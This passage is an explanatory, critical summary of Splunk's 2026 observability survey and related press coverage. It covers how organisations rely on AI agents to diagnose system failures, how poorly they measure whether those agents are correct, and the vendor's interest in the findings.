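Many organisations may not do any of this. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026), published in October, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering workers. Splunk, which Cisco owns, sells monitoring software, including tools for monitoring AI, so it benefits if customers believe their AI needs more monitoring.

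Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports that 62% of survey respondents frequently rely on AI agents to work out why systems broke, and that more than half can't measure whether the agents are right. The second claim may go further than the survey. Cisco's press release, *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), reports that 56% can't measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality", which cover much more than diagnoses. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% of respondents (62 + 56 − 100) often use agents to find the causes of failures and can't measure such metrics.

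The survey also found that 85% think it's important to be able to spot invented answers, while 58% believe they can do so reliably. The 58% figure is a self-assessment that nobody tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) adds that 86% said AI helped them detect problems faster, while 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because of the time spent double-checking the agents' answers. Among respondents, 38% said their organisation hadn't clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring its AI.
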